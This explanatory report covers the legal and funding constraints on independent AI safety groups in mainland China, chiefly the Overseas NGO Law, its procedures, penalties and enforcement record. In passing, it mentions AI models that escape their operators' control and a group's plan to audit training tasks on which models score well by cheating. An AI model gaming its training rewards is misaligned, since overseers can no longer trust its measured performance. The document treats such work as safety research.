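# Legal and funding constraints on AI safety groups in mainland China

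## What counts as an independent AI safety group in mainland China, and which laws apply to it?

AI safety is work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its operators' control. It includes technical research, model testing, policy analysis and training for newcomers. In mainland China, most of this work takes place in universities, state-backed laboratories and AI companies. A few groups work outside those institutions, under laws that determine who may register as a non-profit, who may accept money from abroad and what information may leave the country.

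### What independence means

A group counts as independent if no state body, university or AI developer founded or runs it. It may take government money, advise ministries or publish with a state laboratory and still be independent, as long as its own people decide what it does. A stricter definition would exclude almost every group, because official ties are common in Chinese research. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *China-related AI safety and governance* that most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some affiliation with the government.

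Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the most visible candidate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, its founder and chief executive Brian Tse called it an "independent social enterprise", which is not a national legal form. Tse also said that Concordia takes part in national standard-setting committees, advises the government and helps AI companies write safety frameworks. It wrote one such framework, on managing the risks of the most advanced models, with Shanghai AI Lab, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as a key state-backed laboratory. These ties don't amount to state control, and Concordia counts as independent because an individual founded it and still runs it. It is much harder to judge from outside how freely Concordia could contradict the officials it advises.

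Shanghai AI Lab itself plainly fails the test. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which brings together universities, companies and think tanks, also fails, though less clearly. 80,000 Hours describes its founders as a group of leading institutions, including Tsinghua University. However, the initiative came at least partly from individuals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, traces it to years of manoeuvring by well-placed "policy entrepreneurs", and further back to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew worried about AI in the late 2010s.

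Now take ten students in Beijing who meet every week to read papers on AI risk and have never registered anything. If they run the group themselves, it is independent. If their university enrols it as an official student society and a member of staff approves its programme, the university at least partly runs it, and it is not. Registration has no bearing on independence, but it has a large bearing on what a group can do, since an unregistered one cannot open a bank account, sign a contract or employ anyone in its own name. Nor does informality put its members outside the law. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), points out that the ban on taking funds from overseas NGOs that have neither registered nor filed their activities covers Chinese individuals as well as organisations. (An overseas NGO is a non-profit, non-governmental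 organisation legally established outside the mainland, and Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as outside.)

### How many there are

Public sources in late 2026 show two groups that pass this test and work mainly on AI safety, one of which is Concordia AI. It tests models as well as writing about policy. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that it launched the second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models in July 2026. That autumn, a delegation it sent to the United States briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters and met technology companies in New York and Washington, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

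The other is a younger community that runs courses, often for employees of AI companies. Its founders, CMLKevin and Sun (2026), call it one of the largest AI safety communities in China in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*. On the English-language forum LessWrong, they invited research partnerships and "investments/donations" but did not state the community's legal form. They next plan to place staff alongside the safety teams of Chinese AI companies to find and repair training tasks on which a model can score well by cheating. That arrangement would be a borderline case under the definition, because auditors who work inside a developer stay independent only as long as the developer does not direct them.

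The Intellisia Institute may count as a third group. 80,000 Hours lists it and calls it an independent think tank, and it publishes a weekly update on AI, but its field is international relations in general. The total of two or three is probably too low, since unregistered groups leave no official record and small ones may not advertise themselves.

The institutional side is many times larger. Concordia's survey of the field, published in July 2026, identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten. Output across the field rose from around 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Tse gave an earlier figure of around 31 groups in the podcast interview, but that included any group with a few safety papers, some of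 them in Hong Kong, so the two totals do not show that the field shrank. Both totals are of research groups and could easily miss a group that mostly teaches.

Policy work follows the same pattern. 80,000 Hours names eight Chinese think tanks and university departments that work on AI governance and calls only one of them, Intellisia, independent. AI Safety in China reported that when the national AI safety standards group first met, in March 2026, the director of Shanghai AI Lab chaired it and all four vice-chairs came from state-linked bodies. One of the four came from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry that also supervises overseas NGOs.

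AI developers also have safety staff, though perhaps not many. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment (making models do what people intend) and harm reduction. The two founders base this on impressions from their own contacts, and they are seeking support to fill the gap they describe.

### Where the money comes from

A group with no state, university or corporate parent has to raise its own money, and the donors who treat AI safety as a cause are mostly abroad. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the commitments that FAR.AI, a US non-profit that does safety research, obtained in 2025. Its principal supporters include three American funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood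 Research, another US non-profit, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Stan also reports that the next wave of such money depends on two stock-market listings. British funding is less visible, but 80,000 Hours refers people who want to train for China-related work to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, as well as to Coefficient Giving. None of these examples is a grant to a mainland group, but they indicate where a new group would find donors who already understand its work.

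*Giving China 2024*, a study by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data, cited by EconoTimes, put donations of money and goods in 2023 at 151 billion yuan. Companies gave 76.58% of that and individuals 22.42%. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion), or 9.65% of the total. That is many times what FAR.AI raised, so a general lack of charitable money for science cannot be the only obstacle to funding AI safety groups. The study does not report donations to AI safety separately. The large corporate share also matters to an independent group, because the companies best able to understand its work may be the ones whose models it wants to test.

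Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He may well be right, but EconoTimes, which reported the essay, notes that the available figures do not measure how much such groups receive.

The obvious donors for a mainland group are therefore foreign non-profits, and Chinese law puts the police in charge of overseeing their money.

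### Four bodies of law

Four bodies of law bear on a small AI safety group, each with its own authority behind it.

| Body of law | Main instruments | Authority | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas NGOs | Overseas NGO Law | Ministry of Public Security, through provincial police | Foreign foundations and other non-profits, and mainland people and bodies that take their money or act for them |
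| Domestic non-profits | Charity Law; State Council registration rules | Ministry of Civil Affairs and local civil affairs departments | Social organisations: membership associations, foundations and social service institutions |
| Companies | Company Law | State Administration for Market Regulation and its local counterparts | Any group that registers as a company, whatever its purpose |
| Data and security | Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law, Cybersecurity Law, Counter-Espionage Law | Chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China for data and the Ministry of State Security for espionage | Organisations and individuals, registered or not |

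A group's legal form determines whether the civil affairs departments or the market regulator oversees it. Morgan Lewis describes the rules for businesses as increasingly streamlined and close to international standards, and the rules for non-profits as still complex. The data and security laws apply to groups of either form. They matter more to AI safety work than to most charitable work because testing a model can produce findings that an official might regard as sensitive.

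Everything that involves foreign money is affected by the division of oversight between the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees domestic non-profits, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and oversees overseas NGOs. The Ministry of Public Security's provincial bureaus register overseas NGOs' representative offices, receive their yearly filings and watch for security problems. To open an office, a foreign organisation also needs a professional supervisory unit, which is a government department or state-linked body that agrees to oversee its work. Morgan Lewis sees the division as a sign that foreign organisations face heavier scrutiny. It describes the system before 2017 as fragmented and the system since then as centralised and "security-focused".

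Under the Overseas NGO Law, a mainland group's foreign donor must register with the police, or a Chinese partner must file the donor's project with them. The group does not register under this law, so its chances of getting a foreign grant depend partly on others completing these steps with the police, with whom the group may have no dealings.

Suppose a foundation in California wants to pay a group in Beijing to test Chinese models for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The police help decide whether and how the foundation may fund work in the mainland. Civil affairs officials or the market regulator decide whether the group can exist as a legal entity with a bank account. If the results contain "important data", which Chinese law protects because its misuse could harm national security or the public interest, the group must pass an export review before sending them to California.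 Approval from one authority does not replace approval from another.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

Much of this framework is older than the groups it governs. Tse says Concordia AI was founded around the time of some work for the Beijing Academy of AI, which was established in late 2018. Concordia has therefore never operated under the looser arrangements that overseas funders had before 2017.

- **April 2016.** The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes the Overseas NGO Law.
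- **September 2016.** The Charity Law takes effect. It changes how domestic charitable organisations register and raise funds, as ChinaFile's *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?* (2017) explains.
- **January 2017.** The Overseas NGO Law takes effect, with the police in charge.
- **June 2017.** The Cybersecurity Law takes effect.
- **September and November 2021.** The Data Security Law takes effect, followed by the Personal Information Protection Law.
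- **July 2023.** A revised Counter-Espionage Law takes effect, with a broader definition of spying.
- **December 2023.** Legislators amend the Charity Law. Article 4 now states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, EconoTimes notes.
- **January 2025.** Pudong, a district of Shanghai, brings in rules that let overseas NGOs in economics and technology charge reasonable fees for non-profit activities, once they have made the necessary filing. The district also undertakes to help them find a professional supervisory unit, according to Morgan Lewis.
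- **January 2026.** Lin-gang, a special area within Shanghai's free trade zone, goes further: its authorities may now act as the professional supervisory unit for technology organisations themselves. In the same month an amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect, with a new clause on AI.
- **October 2026.** Concordia AI's newsletter analyses new Chinese export controls on AI and concludes that they do not put an end to open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download.

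## What does the Overseas NGO Law allow and forbid?

The Overseas NGO Law allows a foreign non-profit to work in mainland China by opening a representative office or by running a project of up to one year with a Chinese partner. Article 9 forbids an organisation that has done neither from carrying out any activity in the mainland or paying anyone there to do so. Article 32 forbids people and organisations in the mainland from taking such an organisation's money.

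The law has 54 articles, and the Chinese text is authoritative. The official English translation is on the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's website as *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2018), and ChinaFile publishes the Chinese and English together. In a few places the English is less precise than the Chinese, and the differences matter to a small group. The law has been amended only once, in November 2017, when the legislature changed eleven laws at once, according to *中華人民共和国海外非政府組織国内活動管理法* (2026), a translation that JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, updated in March 2026.

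### Whom the law covers and what they may do

Article 2 defines overseas NGOs as foundations, social groups, think tanks "and other" non-governmental non-profits. The list is open-ended, so the law covers an American non-profit that tests AI models as well as a grant-making foundation. Foreign companies and foreign government agencies do not fit the definition.

Article 3 lets overseas NGOs work for the public benefit in the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport and environmental protection, and in poverty and disaster relief. The Chinese word translated as "science" in the official English is *keji*, which means science and technology, so technical work on AI safety fits easily. The Ministry of Public Security publishes a catalogue of permitted projects and the professional supervisory units responsible for each. The 2019 edition lists 237 types of project in eight fields,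 45 more than the original, according to China Development Brief's *List of fields of activity and supervisory units for overseas NGOs updated*.

Article 5 bars overseas NGOs from endangering China's unity, security or ethnic harmony, and from harming national or public interests. It also bars them from engaging in or funding profit-making or political activities, and from illegally engaging in or funding religious activities.

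As worded, Article 5's ban on profit-making applies to the activity, whatever the legal form of whoever carries it out. A grant that paid a company to run a free course on AI risk would not obviously breach it, but a grant to develop software for sale probably would. The text gives no test for mixed cases, such as a company that runs free courses and also sells safety advice to AI developers.

### When AI policy advice becomes political

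The law does not define "political", which is awkward for groups whose work includes advising on how the state should regulate AI. The fullest official explanation came before the law passed. Kan (2015), in *Draft Law to Facilitate NGO Operations*, wrote as deputy director of a legal committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) that "the most important content of 'politics' is state power". Kan gave the example of foreign money for people who take part in elections, and said overseas NGOs were otherwise free to do as they liked. Advice on how to test a language model would be safe under that reading. However, Kan was answering foreign organisations' questions about a draft, and his
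 explanation does not bind the police.

Officials were less forthcoming after the law passed. At the press conference in April 2016, they declined to give specific examples of conduct that would break it, according to a Reuters report cited in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China passes new laws on foreign NGOs amid international criticism* (2016).

The ministry's catalogue is better evidence, because it lists some policy work as permitted. China Development Brief's *List of Fields of Activity, Categories of Projects and Professional Supervisory Units* includes research on how the government makes, carries out and monitors economic policy, as well as "policy consultancy" on trade and investment. Policy research is therefore not political merely because it concerns government decisions. However, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) counts advocacy among the fields subject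 to broad informal prohibitions in China.

The safest AI policy work is probably research that a ministry or standards committee has requested and that matches a catalogue entry. A study comparing Chinese and European rules on model testing also looks fairly safe. A public campaign to halt the training of large models would be much riskier, even if its organisers cared only about safety, because it would put pressure on the state from outside. The risk of a report criticising a ministry's response to an AI accident is harder to judge, partly because Article 47 also penalises spreading "harmful information" that damages national interests.

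The police decide such cases first. Under Article 17, they can tell a Chinese partner to stop a project they believe breaches Article 5, even if the partner filed it correctly. A university with many other foreign projects to protect has good reason to avoid projects whose legality is doubtful.

### Opening a representative office

A representative office suits an organisation that wants a lasting presence. The law sets out these steps:

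1. The organisation must have existed and done substantive work outside the mainland for at least two years. It must also be able to bear civil liability and have aims that benefit the public (Article 10).
2. It obtains the consent of a professional supervisory unit, which it chooses from the published lists (Article 11).
3. Within 30 days of that consent, it applies to the police, with evidence about its chief representative, premises and source of funds. The police may ask experts to assess the application and must decide within 60 days (Article 12).
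4. The police issue a certificate that fixes the office's name, address, field of work, geographical area, chief representative and supervisory unit. With it, the office can register for tax, obtain an official seal and open a bank account (Article 13).
5. By 31 December each year, the office sends its supervisory unit a plan of the next year's projects and spending. It files the plan with the police within ten days of the unit's approval (Article 19).
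6. By 31 January, it sends the unit a report on the past year, including audited accounts. The report goes to the police by 31 March for the annual inspection, and the office also publishes it online (Article 31).

Finding a supervisory unit can easily be the hardest part. The law gives the police 60 days to answer but sets no deadline for the unit, which has no duty to accept anyone. Morgan Lewis reports that potential units worry about liability for supporting a foreign non-profit. The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-linked body, is eligible and would be a natural choice for an AI organisation. Article 40 requires a unit that agrees to supervise the office and help the police investigate violations.

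The two-year rule excludes new organisations, so a charity founded in January 2026 to fund AI safety could not apply to open an office before January 2028. An office must stay within its registered field and area (Article 18) and report the details of its staff to its supervisory unit and the police (Article 27). It may not recruit members in the mainland unless the State Council, China's cabinet, provides otherwise (Article 28), so an overseas AI safety society could not normally use an office to build a local membership. The office is not a legal person, and its parent organisation abroad is responsible for its liabilities (Article 15).

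### Filing a temporary activity

An overseas NGO without an office can run a temporary activity, but only with an eligible Chinese partner. Article 16 names four kinds:

- state organs, such as ministries and local government departments;
- people's organisations, which are official mass bodies such as the national trade union federation;
- public institutions, which include public universities and state research institutes;
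- social organisations, the domestic non-profits that civil affairs departments register.

Companies and unregistered groups are not eligible partners, even if a company states a social purpose. A group registered as a company therefore cannot file a foreign donor's project itself. It has to find a university or another eligible body willing to file the project and answer to the police for it.

Suppose the foundation in California wants to fund a model-testing project with a public university in Beijing, starting on 1 September. The university first obtains any approval that state rules require for such cooperation. By 17 August, 15 days before the start, it files the project with the police where it is based. The file contains proof that the foundation legally exists, their written agreement, the project's purpose, place and dates, and evidence of the budget and funding source. The university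 also includes its bank details and the approval documents. The project can run until the end of the following August, and the university must file again if the project needs longer. Within 30 days of the project's end, both sides report to the police on what they did and how they spent the money (Article 30).

The official English translation puts the one-year limit in a paragraph about emergencies such as disaster relief. In the Chinese text, the limit has its own paragraph and covers every temporary activity. The two-year rule in Article 10 applies only to offices, so a new foundation can use the temporary activity route.

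Filing is easier than registration but is more than a notification. Shawn Shieh, formerly of China Development Brief, explains in ChinaFile's *The Origins of China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* that the parties must inform the police but do not have to wait for their approval. However, the Chinese partner still needs approval under its own rules, and the police can stop the project later. The law also leaves "temporary activity" undefined. In late 2017, ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* treated grants to mainland organisations as activities that need a filing but found it unclear whether a short meeting needed one.

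### Who may accept the money

Article 32 bars organisations and individuals in the mainland from accepting funding or commissions from an overseas NGO that has neither registered an office nor filed a temporary activity, and from acting as its agent, openly or in disguise. The Chinese term for the organisations covered, *danwei*, means any workplace or institution, including companies, universities and non-profits. The article has no exception for small sums or worthy purposes. Because the ban includes commissions, a group cannot avoid it by calling a grant a consulting contract.

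The Chinese text of Article 9 forbids the overseas NGO to finance mainland people or organisations to carry out activities in the mainland. The English translation adds "on its behalf", which could mislead a group that designed its own project into thinking it may take the grant.

Article 32 bans individuals as well as organizations in mainland China from accepting money from an overseas NGO that has neither registered nor filed. The ban would cover, for example, a doctoral student in Shanghai who receives $3,000 from such an American non-profit to run a reading group on AI risk. It is less clear how the ban applies when the donor has no activity of its own in China.

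Even a registered overseas NGO may spend money only within the field and area on its certificate, and an overseas NGO that files a project must keep to its agreement with the Chinese partner (Article 23). Article 20 also forbids overseas NGOs to impose conditions that violate Chinese law. A contract that obliged a group to send restricted data to a foreign funder would therefore risk violating both this law and the data laws.

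### Fundraising and bank accounts

An overseas NGO may not solicit donations in the mainland. It can spend lawful money from abroad, interest from mainland bank deposits and other funds lawfully acquired in the mainland (Article 21). The NPC Standing Committee's official explanation of the draft law, *关于《中华人民共和国境外非政府组织管理法（草案）》的说明* (2016), records that the first draft would also have barred overseas NGOs from accepting unsolicited donations. According to *China vows open doors for foreign human rights NGOs* (Ding, 2016), a report in the state-run Global Times, legislative official Guo Linmao justified the remaining ban by saying that representative offices are not legal entities.

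Money for mainland projects has to pass through one of two kinds of account (Article 22). An organisation with a mainland office uses the account that the office has reported to the police. For a temporary activity, the money goes through the Chinese partner's account, and the partner must keep separate books and spend it only on the project. A transfer to a researcher's personal account would breach this rule even if the project had a valid filing. According to NPC Standing Committee records, legislators extended the rule to Chinese partners and individuals days before the final vote to avoid a gap in supervision.

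### Penalties for both sides

City-level police can punish the overseas NGO and the people who work with it, but only the provincial police or the ministry can withdraw an office's registration.

| Article | Conduct | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A registered office, or either party to a filed project, breaks the rules on matters such as scope, fundraising or bank accounts | Warning or an order to suspend activities; confiscation of illegal gains; in serious cases, loss of registration or a ban on the project |
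| 46 | An overseas NGO works in the mainland or funds others there without registering or filing; a mainland organisation or person knowingly cooperates with it or takes its money | Ban or order to stop; confiscation; a warning to those directly responsible, or up to 10 days' detention in serious cases |
| 47 | An overseas NGO or its office illegally obtains state secrets, spreads harmful information, funds political activity or otherwise harms national security | Loss of registration or a ban on the project; up to 15 days' detention for those directly responsible; prosecution for crimes such as subversion |
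| 48 | An overseas NGO has lost its registration, or the police have banned its activities | No office or temporary activity for five years; for conduct under Article 47, the ministry may also bar it with no time limit |
| 50 | A person from outside the mainland breaks the law | An order to leave, or deportation |

Article 32 forbids a group to take money from an unregistered donor whether or not it knows the donor's status, but Article 46 penalises only groups that do so "knowingly". A group that asked for the donor's registration certificate or filing record and received a convincing forgery should have a defence. A group that never asked would be in a weaker position, particularly if its founders had written publicly about the law.

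These articles impose no fines, but losing the grant and having its founder detained for a few days could still end a small group's work. The investigation may also be disruptive. Once the police suspect a violation, they can enter premises, question anyone connected with the matter, copy documents and seize property (Article 41). They can also inspect bank accounts and ask a court to freeze them (Article 42).

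### Exchanges between universities and research institutes

Under Article 53, overseas schools, hospitals, and research institutes and academic organisations in natural science and engineering follow other state regulations, rather than the two routes, when they cooperate with mainland bodies of the same kinds. A joint project on interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) between a Canadian university and one in Beijing would normally fall under this exception.

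The exemption in Article 53 mostly excludes social science. In the Chinese text, "natural science and engineering" more naturally modifies both research institutes and academic organisations, although the official English could be read as covering academic organisations in every discipline. Ding likewise reported that the law would still apply to social science institutions, and Article 2 expressly covers think tanks. An overseas institute that studies how governments should regulate AI therefore cannot rely on Article 53 simply because its subject is a technology. The exemption does not limit schools by discipline, so a university's law faculty may be able to discuss AI regulation with a Chinese university on easier terms than an independent think tank with the same expertise.

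The exemption applies only if the overseas organisation and its Chinese counterpart are each a school, a hospital, or a research institute or academic organisation in natural science or engineering. A foundation that funds research is not itself a research institute, so its grants stay under the ordinary rules. An overseas non-profit laboratory that does technical safety work has a better case for qualifying. The law leaves unclear whether a small company or an informal group of researchers could count as a research institute. The exemption is therefore most useful to the universities and state laboratories that already do most of China's AI safety research.

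Even exempt cooperation must comply with Article 5, including its ban on political activity. In the official English version, violators face "criminal liability", but the Chinese term means legal liability in general. On the day the law passed, Human Rights in China's *China's New FNGO Law Seeks to Divide and Conquer China's Civil Society* (2016) objected that nobody had explained what "exempt" meant. Article 53 itself leaves the details to regulations it does not name.

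The law committee told legislators who asked that the Overseas NGO Law did not cover Chinese scholars who take posts in overseas scientific and academic organisations or attend their events, according to NPC Standing Committee records. A Chinese researcher does not need a police filing under this law to speak at an academic AI safety conference in London.

### Why the government wrote the law

Before 2017, most foreign non-profits in China worked in a legal grey area. Rules from 2004 let them register offices with the Ministry of Civil Affairs if they found a supervisory unit, but only 29 had done so by 2015, according to Shieh's ChinaFile essay. Many others registered as businesses, and Kan counted more than 630 on the commercial registers. Kan also argued that overseas NGOs themselves had asked for clearer rules.

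In 2010 Yunnan province adopted milder rules than the later national law, requiring foreign NGOs to file their partners, funding and activities with its civil affairs and foreign affairs departments. By 2013, according to Shieh, leaders of the Ministry of Civil Affairs were praising these rules as a model for the whole country. But a vice-minister of public security, Yang Huanning, presented the draft of a national law in December 2014. Yang told legislators that overseas NGOs had helped China's public welfare work, that their activities were growing, and that the Communist Party's leadership had called for stronger management of them.

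Yang dated the start of drafting to late April 2014. Shieh notes that the National Security Commission, a new body under Xi Jinping, first met that month, and infers that the commission decided at that meeting to put the police in charge. The official record does not mention that decision, but it shows that legislators consulted the commission's office during the later revisions, so security officials had a part in the final text.

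The draft changed over the next 16 months. Legislators replaced police permits for temporary activities with filings, because requiring permits for so many projects would have disrupted normal exchanges. They removed a five-year limit on the life of an office and a rule that foreigners could make up no more than half its staff. They added Article 53 after legislators, government departments and members of the public complained that the definition of an overseas NGO was too broad.

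Other changes tightened the law. Legislators deleted a chapter that would have let overseas NGOs set up foundations and other non-profits inside China. The law committee's stated reason was consistency, since the law provided for only two forms of activity. Shieh says instead that the police saw the chapter as a loophole through which foreign organisations could work covertly. As a result of the deletion, a foreign funder of AI safety cannot use this law to found a Chinese charity and make grants through it. The Standing Committee passed the final text by 147 votes to one, with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's page of legislative records, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities of...*.

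Officials presented the law as a source of order and protection. Article 4 promises legal protection to overseas NGOs that follow the rules. Guo argued that the police could serve foreign organisations well because they already handled visas and foreigners' affairs. Hao Yunhong, who led the ministry's office for foreign NGOs, said that only an "extremely small number" had harmed national security, according to Devex's *China's foreign NGO law could weigh on the grassroots*. In Beijing Review's *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law*, Zhu Jidong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accused some foreign NGOs of promoting a "color revolution", a popular uprising like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments, and cited Russian and Indian restrictions as precedents.

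Critics saw the law as a means of controlling Chinese civil society. Sharon Hom, the director of Human Rights in China, warned that the authorities could change which groups were welcome at any time. *The Foreign NGOs Management Law*, a collection of academic commentary, called several provisions extremely vague and judged that the limits on foreign NGOs significantly outweighed the benefits.

Shieh is no admirer of the law but disagrees with part of this criticism. Local authorities could already close unregistered groups under even vaguer rules from 2000, but usually did so only when they saw a threat. Shieh thinks the new law was meant to steer foreign NGOs towards officially approved fields and away from rights work, advocacy and religion, and that its detailed procedures also restrain the police. Some late amendments support that last point. One allows the police to search and seize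 only when they suspect a violation, and another makes agencies as well as individual officials liable for neglecting their duties or abusing their power.

These restraints are weakest where the law relies on undefined terms such as "political" and "national interests", and the critics are more persuasive on that point. Shieh's account of the law's general purpose fits the drafting record better than the idea that Beijing wanted foreign NGOs to leave. If that had been the aim, legislators would probably not have simplified temporary projects and exempted scientific exchanges. *Enforcing Boundaries*, a later academic study, similarly concludes that the law tries to keep the benefits of foreign NGOs while limiting their influence on domestic policy. AI safety work can bring both the benefits and the influence, because the same group may test models in one project and advise on regulation in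 the next.

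## How has the Overseas NGO Law been applied since 2017?

By 2026 overseas NGOs had 728 representative offices in the mainland and had filed more than 6,000 temporary activities since 2017. Many of the offices belong to trade associations. The authorities have announced very few penalties. The main difficulty for small organisations is finding a professional supervisory unit, and two recent sets of rules in Shanghai are meant to make that easier for technology organisations.

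### Offices and temporary activities

Nobody knows how many overseas NGOs worked in China before the law. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People*, a US think tank's essay from the second half of 2024, gives a range of 1,000 to 6,000 for the peak in the 2010s. The range is wide partly because it includes organisations that never registered, whose number can only be estimated. Official registers listed only several hundred.

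The number of overseas NGOs in China also depends on the definition used. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2024) includes private universities and hospitals, such as Harvard and the Cleveland Clinic, alongside foundations and aid charities. A count that includes every foreign university with a Chinese project will be far higher than one limited to charities with staff in Beijing.

The figures since 2017 are firmer because the Ministry of Public Security publishes lists of offices and filings. The number of registered offices grew quickly at first. *Registered overseas NGOs increase on mainland* (Li, 2020) reports 305 offices at the end of 2017 and 524 at the end of 2019. China Development Brief's *The Statistics on ONGO Registrations and Temporary Activities by December 2019*, a translation of ministry figures, gives 511 for the end of 2019. The difference may be offices that had already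 closed. *Visually Understanding the Data on Foreign NGO Representative Offices and Temporary Activities* (Batke, 2022) puts the total at 611 by mid-2022.

| Date | Offices | Temporary activities since 2017 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 305 | | Li |
| End of 2018 | 441 | | Li |
| End of 2019 | 511 | 2,442 | China Development Brief |
| Mid-2022 | 611 | 4,257 | Batke |
| Second half of 2024 | 672 (758 registered, 86 since closed) | 6,265 | German Marshall Fund |
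| March 2026 | 728 | | Morgan Lewis |

Growth slowed in 2020. ChinaFile's *A Look Back at Foreign NGOs in China in 2020* (2021) leaves open how much of the slowdown came from the pandemic and how much from worse foreign relations or tighter political control. In May and June 2022, around the time of Shanghai's long lockdown, overseas NGOs began 54 temporary activities, compared with 97 in the same months of 2017. Activity then recovered, and overseas NGOs filed about 2,000 more projects between mid-2022 and the second half of 2024.

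In 2025, 62 overseas NGOs opened new offices, which Morgan Lewis calls a five-year high. That is still well below the early years; the total grew by 136 in 2018. Closures have also increased. ICNL counted 46 between 2018 and 2022, and the German Marshall Fund found 86 about two years later. The Colombian Coffee Growers Federation and a Brazilian transport confederation both left without giving a reason.

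The number of foreign NGOs active today is probably well above 728, because that count of offices leaves out organisations that work only through temporary activities. One organisation may file dozens of these activities, so the figures cannot show how far above 728 the number is. Comparing the 728 offices with the earlier 1,000 to 6,000 organisations therefore does not establish that most left, though the German Marshall Fund, which wants Beijing to welcome foreign NGOs back, comes close to concluding this.

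### Which fields grew

Business groups have fared best under the law. In 2012, according to a China Development Brief study cited by the German Marshall Fund, 19% of foreign NGOs in China focused on the environment, 16.3% on health and HIV, and 12.2% on education. By 2022, trade and international relations led the ranking, while education was third, health fourth and the environment seventh. ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) found that trade and industry associations accounted for nearly 80% of the offices registered in 2021. The German Marshall Fund found no foreign NGO in China that still focused on human rights or LGBTQ issues, work that officials had previously tolerated.

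Some of this shift may come from differences in counting. A 2012 survey of NGOs could easily have missed trade associations, which few people think of as NGOs. A lower rank also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer organisations work on health or the environment.

Other fields took the first four places in 2022, so science and technology ranked fifth at best. The number of offices in the field is harder to establish. ChinaFile's *Registered Foreign NGO Representative Offices Interactive Map and Filterable Table*, a copy of the police register from July 2022, lists each office's sectors of work. But one office can belong to several sectors, and ChinaFile calls its sorting "more art than science". The register includes some technical bodies, such as the Korea Institute of Industrial Technology.

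About half of all temporary activities relate to education, and Hong Kong organisations start about half of the total. A short course on AI safety at a mainland university would therefore look fairly familiar to the officials who receive the filing.

The statistics include only what the police accepted. ChinaFile concluded that local officials could enforce unspoken limits on which organisations registered, where they worked and what they worked on, without Beijing writing those limits into law. ICNL reports that trade associations and educational organisations get preferential treatment, and that police have pressed overseas NGOs to stop working with Chinese groups that the police associate with rights issues, sometimes refusing filings for work with them.

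Some foreign organisations responded by changing what they do. Plantan, in *Transnational Civil Society and Authoritarian Politics in China and Russia*, drew on more than 25 interviews from 2022 and 2023 and found that funders could still work on certain topics in China. Plantan advises funders to coordinate so that they do not all crowd into one or two permitted areas, and suggests joint projects in third countries for those that can no longer work in the mainland. The police may still apply the law to such projects. According to ICNL, some police bureaus have applied it to foreign organisations that fund or work with Chinese non-profits outside the mainland, although its text does not extend that far. It is unclear how many bureaus do this, but a foreign funder of an AI safety workshop in Singapore would have reason to check before paying for a mainland non-profit to attend.

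### Why supervisory units say no

Few potential supervisory units have much reason to take on an overseas NGO, since they gain little if its office does well and may share the blame if it gets into trouble. The German Marshall Fund says that units "not only fear their responsibilities but also lack incentives", which makes registration hardest for little-known organisations with few resources. The law is also vague about the unit's duties, as Morgan Lewis points out, so officials cannot easily judge in advance how much work or risk they would take on.

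This probably helps explain why trade associations do so well. A commerce department that supervises a foreign business association gains contacts it already wants with companies and investors. A science department that supervised an AI safety charity would gain expertise in testing models, but it would also have to answer for a foreign organisation that looks for faults in Chinese technology. Officials who write safety standards might welcome that expertise, but they would still have to convince their superiors.

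Registration officially takes 60 days, but the German Marshall Fund reports that it generally takes six to twelve months. The 60 days cover only the police's decision, whereas the longer figure probably includes at least part of the search for a supervisory unit. The distinction hardly matters to a small organisation, which has to pay staff and lawyers throughout without knowing whether it will be registered.

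Delays continue after registration. Give2Asia, a registered US organisation that coordinates international donations to China, waits three to four months for full approval of each grant. Money for testing a new AI model could therefore arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

An overseas NGO does not need a supervisory unit to run a temporary activity, but its Chinese partner may need approval. If the partner is a social organisation, its own supervisory unit must approve the project, according to ICNL. The police may then ask for more information or decline to accept the filing, which in effect denies permission. Local governments also tend to be cautious about supporting grant proposals because they fear reprisals, according to the German Marshall Fund.

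### Known penalties

Public reports identify three overseas NGOs in cases where the police imposed penalties under the law.

The first case concerned Rainbow China, a Hong Kong non-profit that works on LGBT rights and HIV. In January 2019, police in Shenzhen detained its head, Cheung Kam Hung, who was planning to travel on to Fujian province for the organisation's work and had not filed a temporary activity, ChinaFile reports. They held Cheung for three days; the law allows up to ten. On release, Cheung was given a deportation notice and barred from the mainland for five years. The notice, which ChinaFile saw in a photograph, cited the Exit and Entry Administration Law rather than the Overseas NGO Law.

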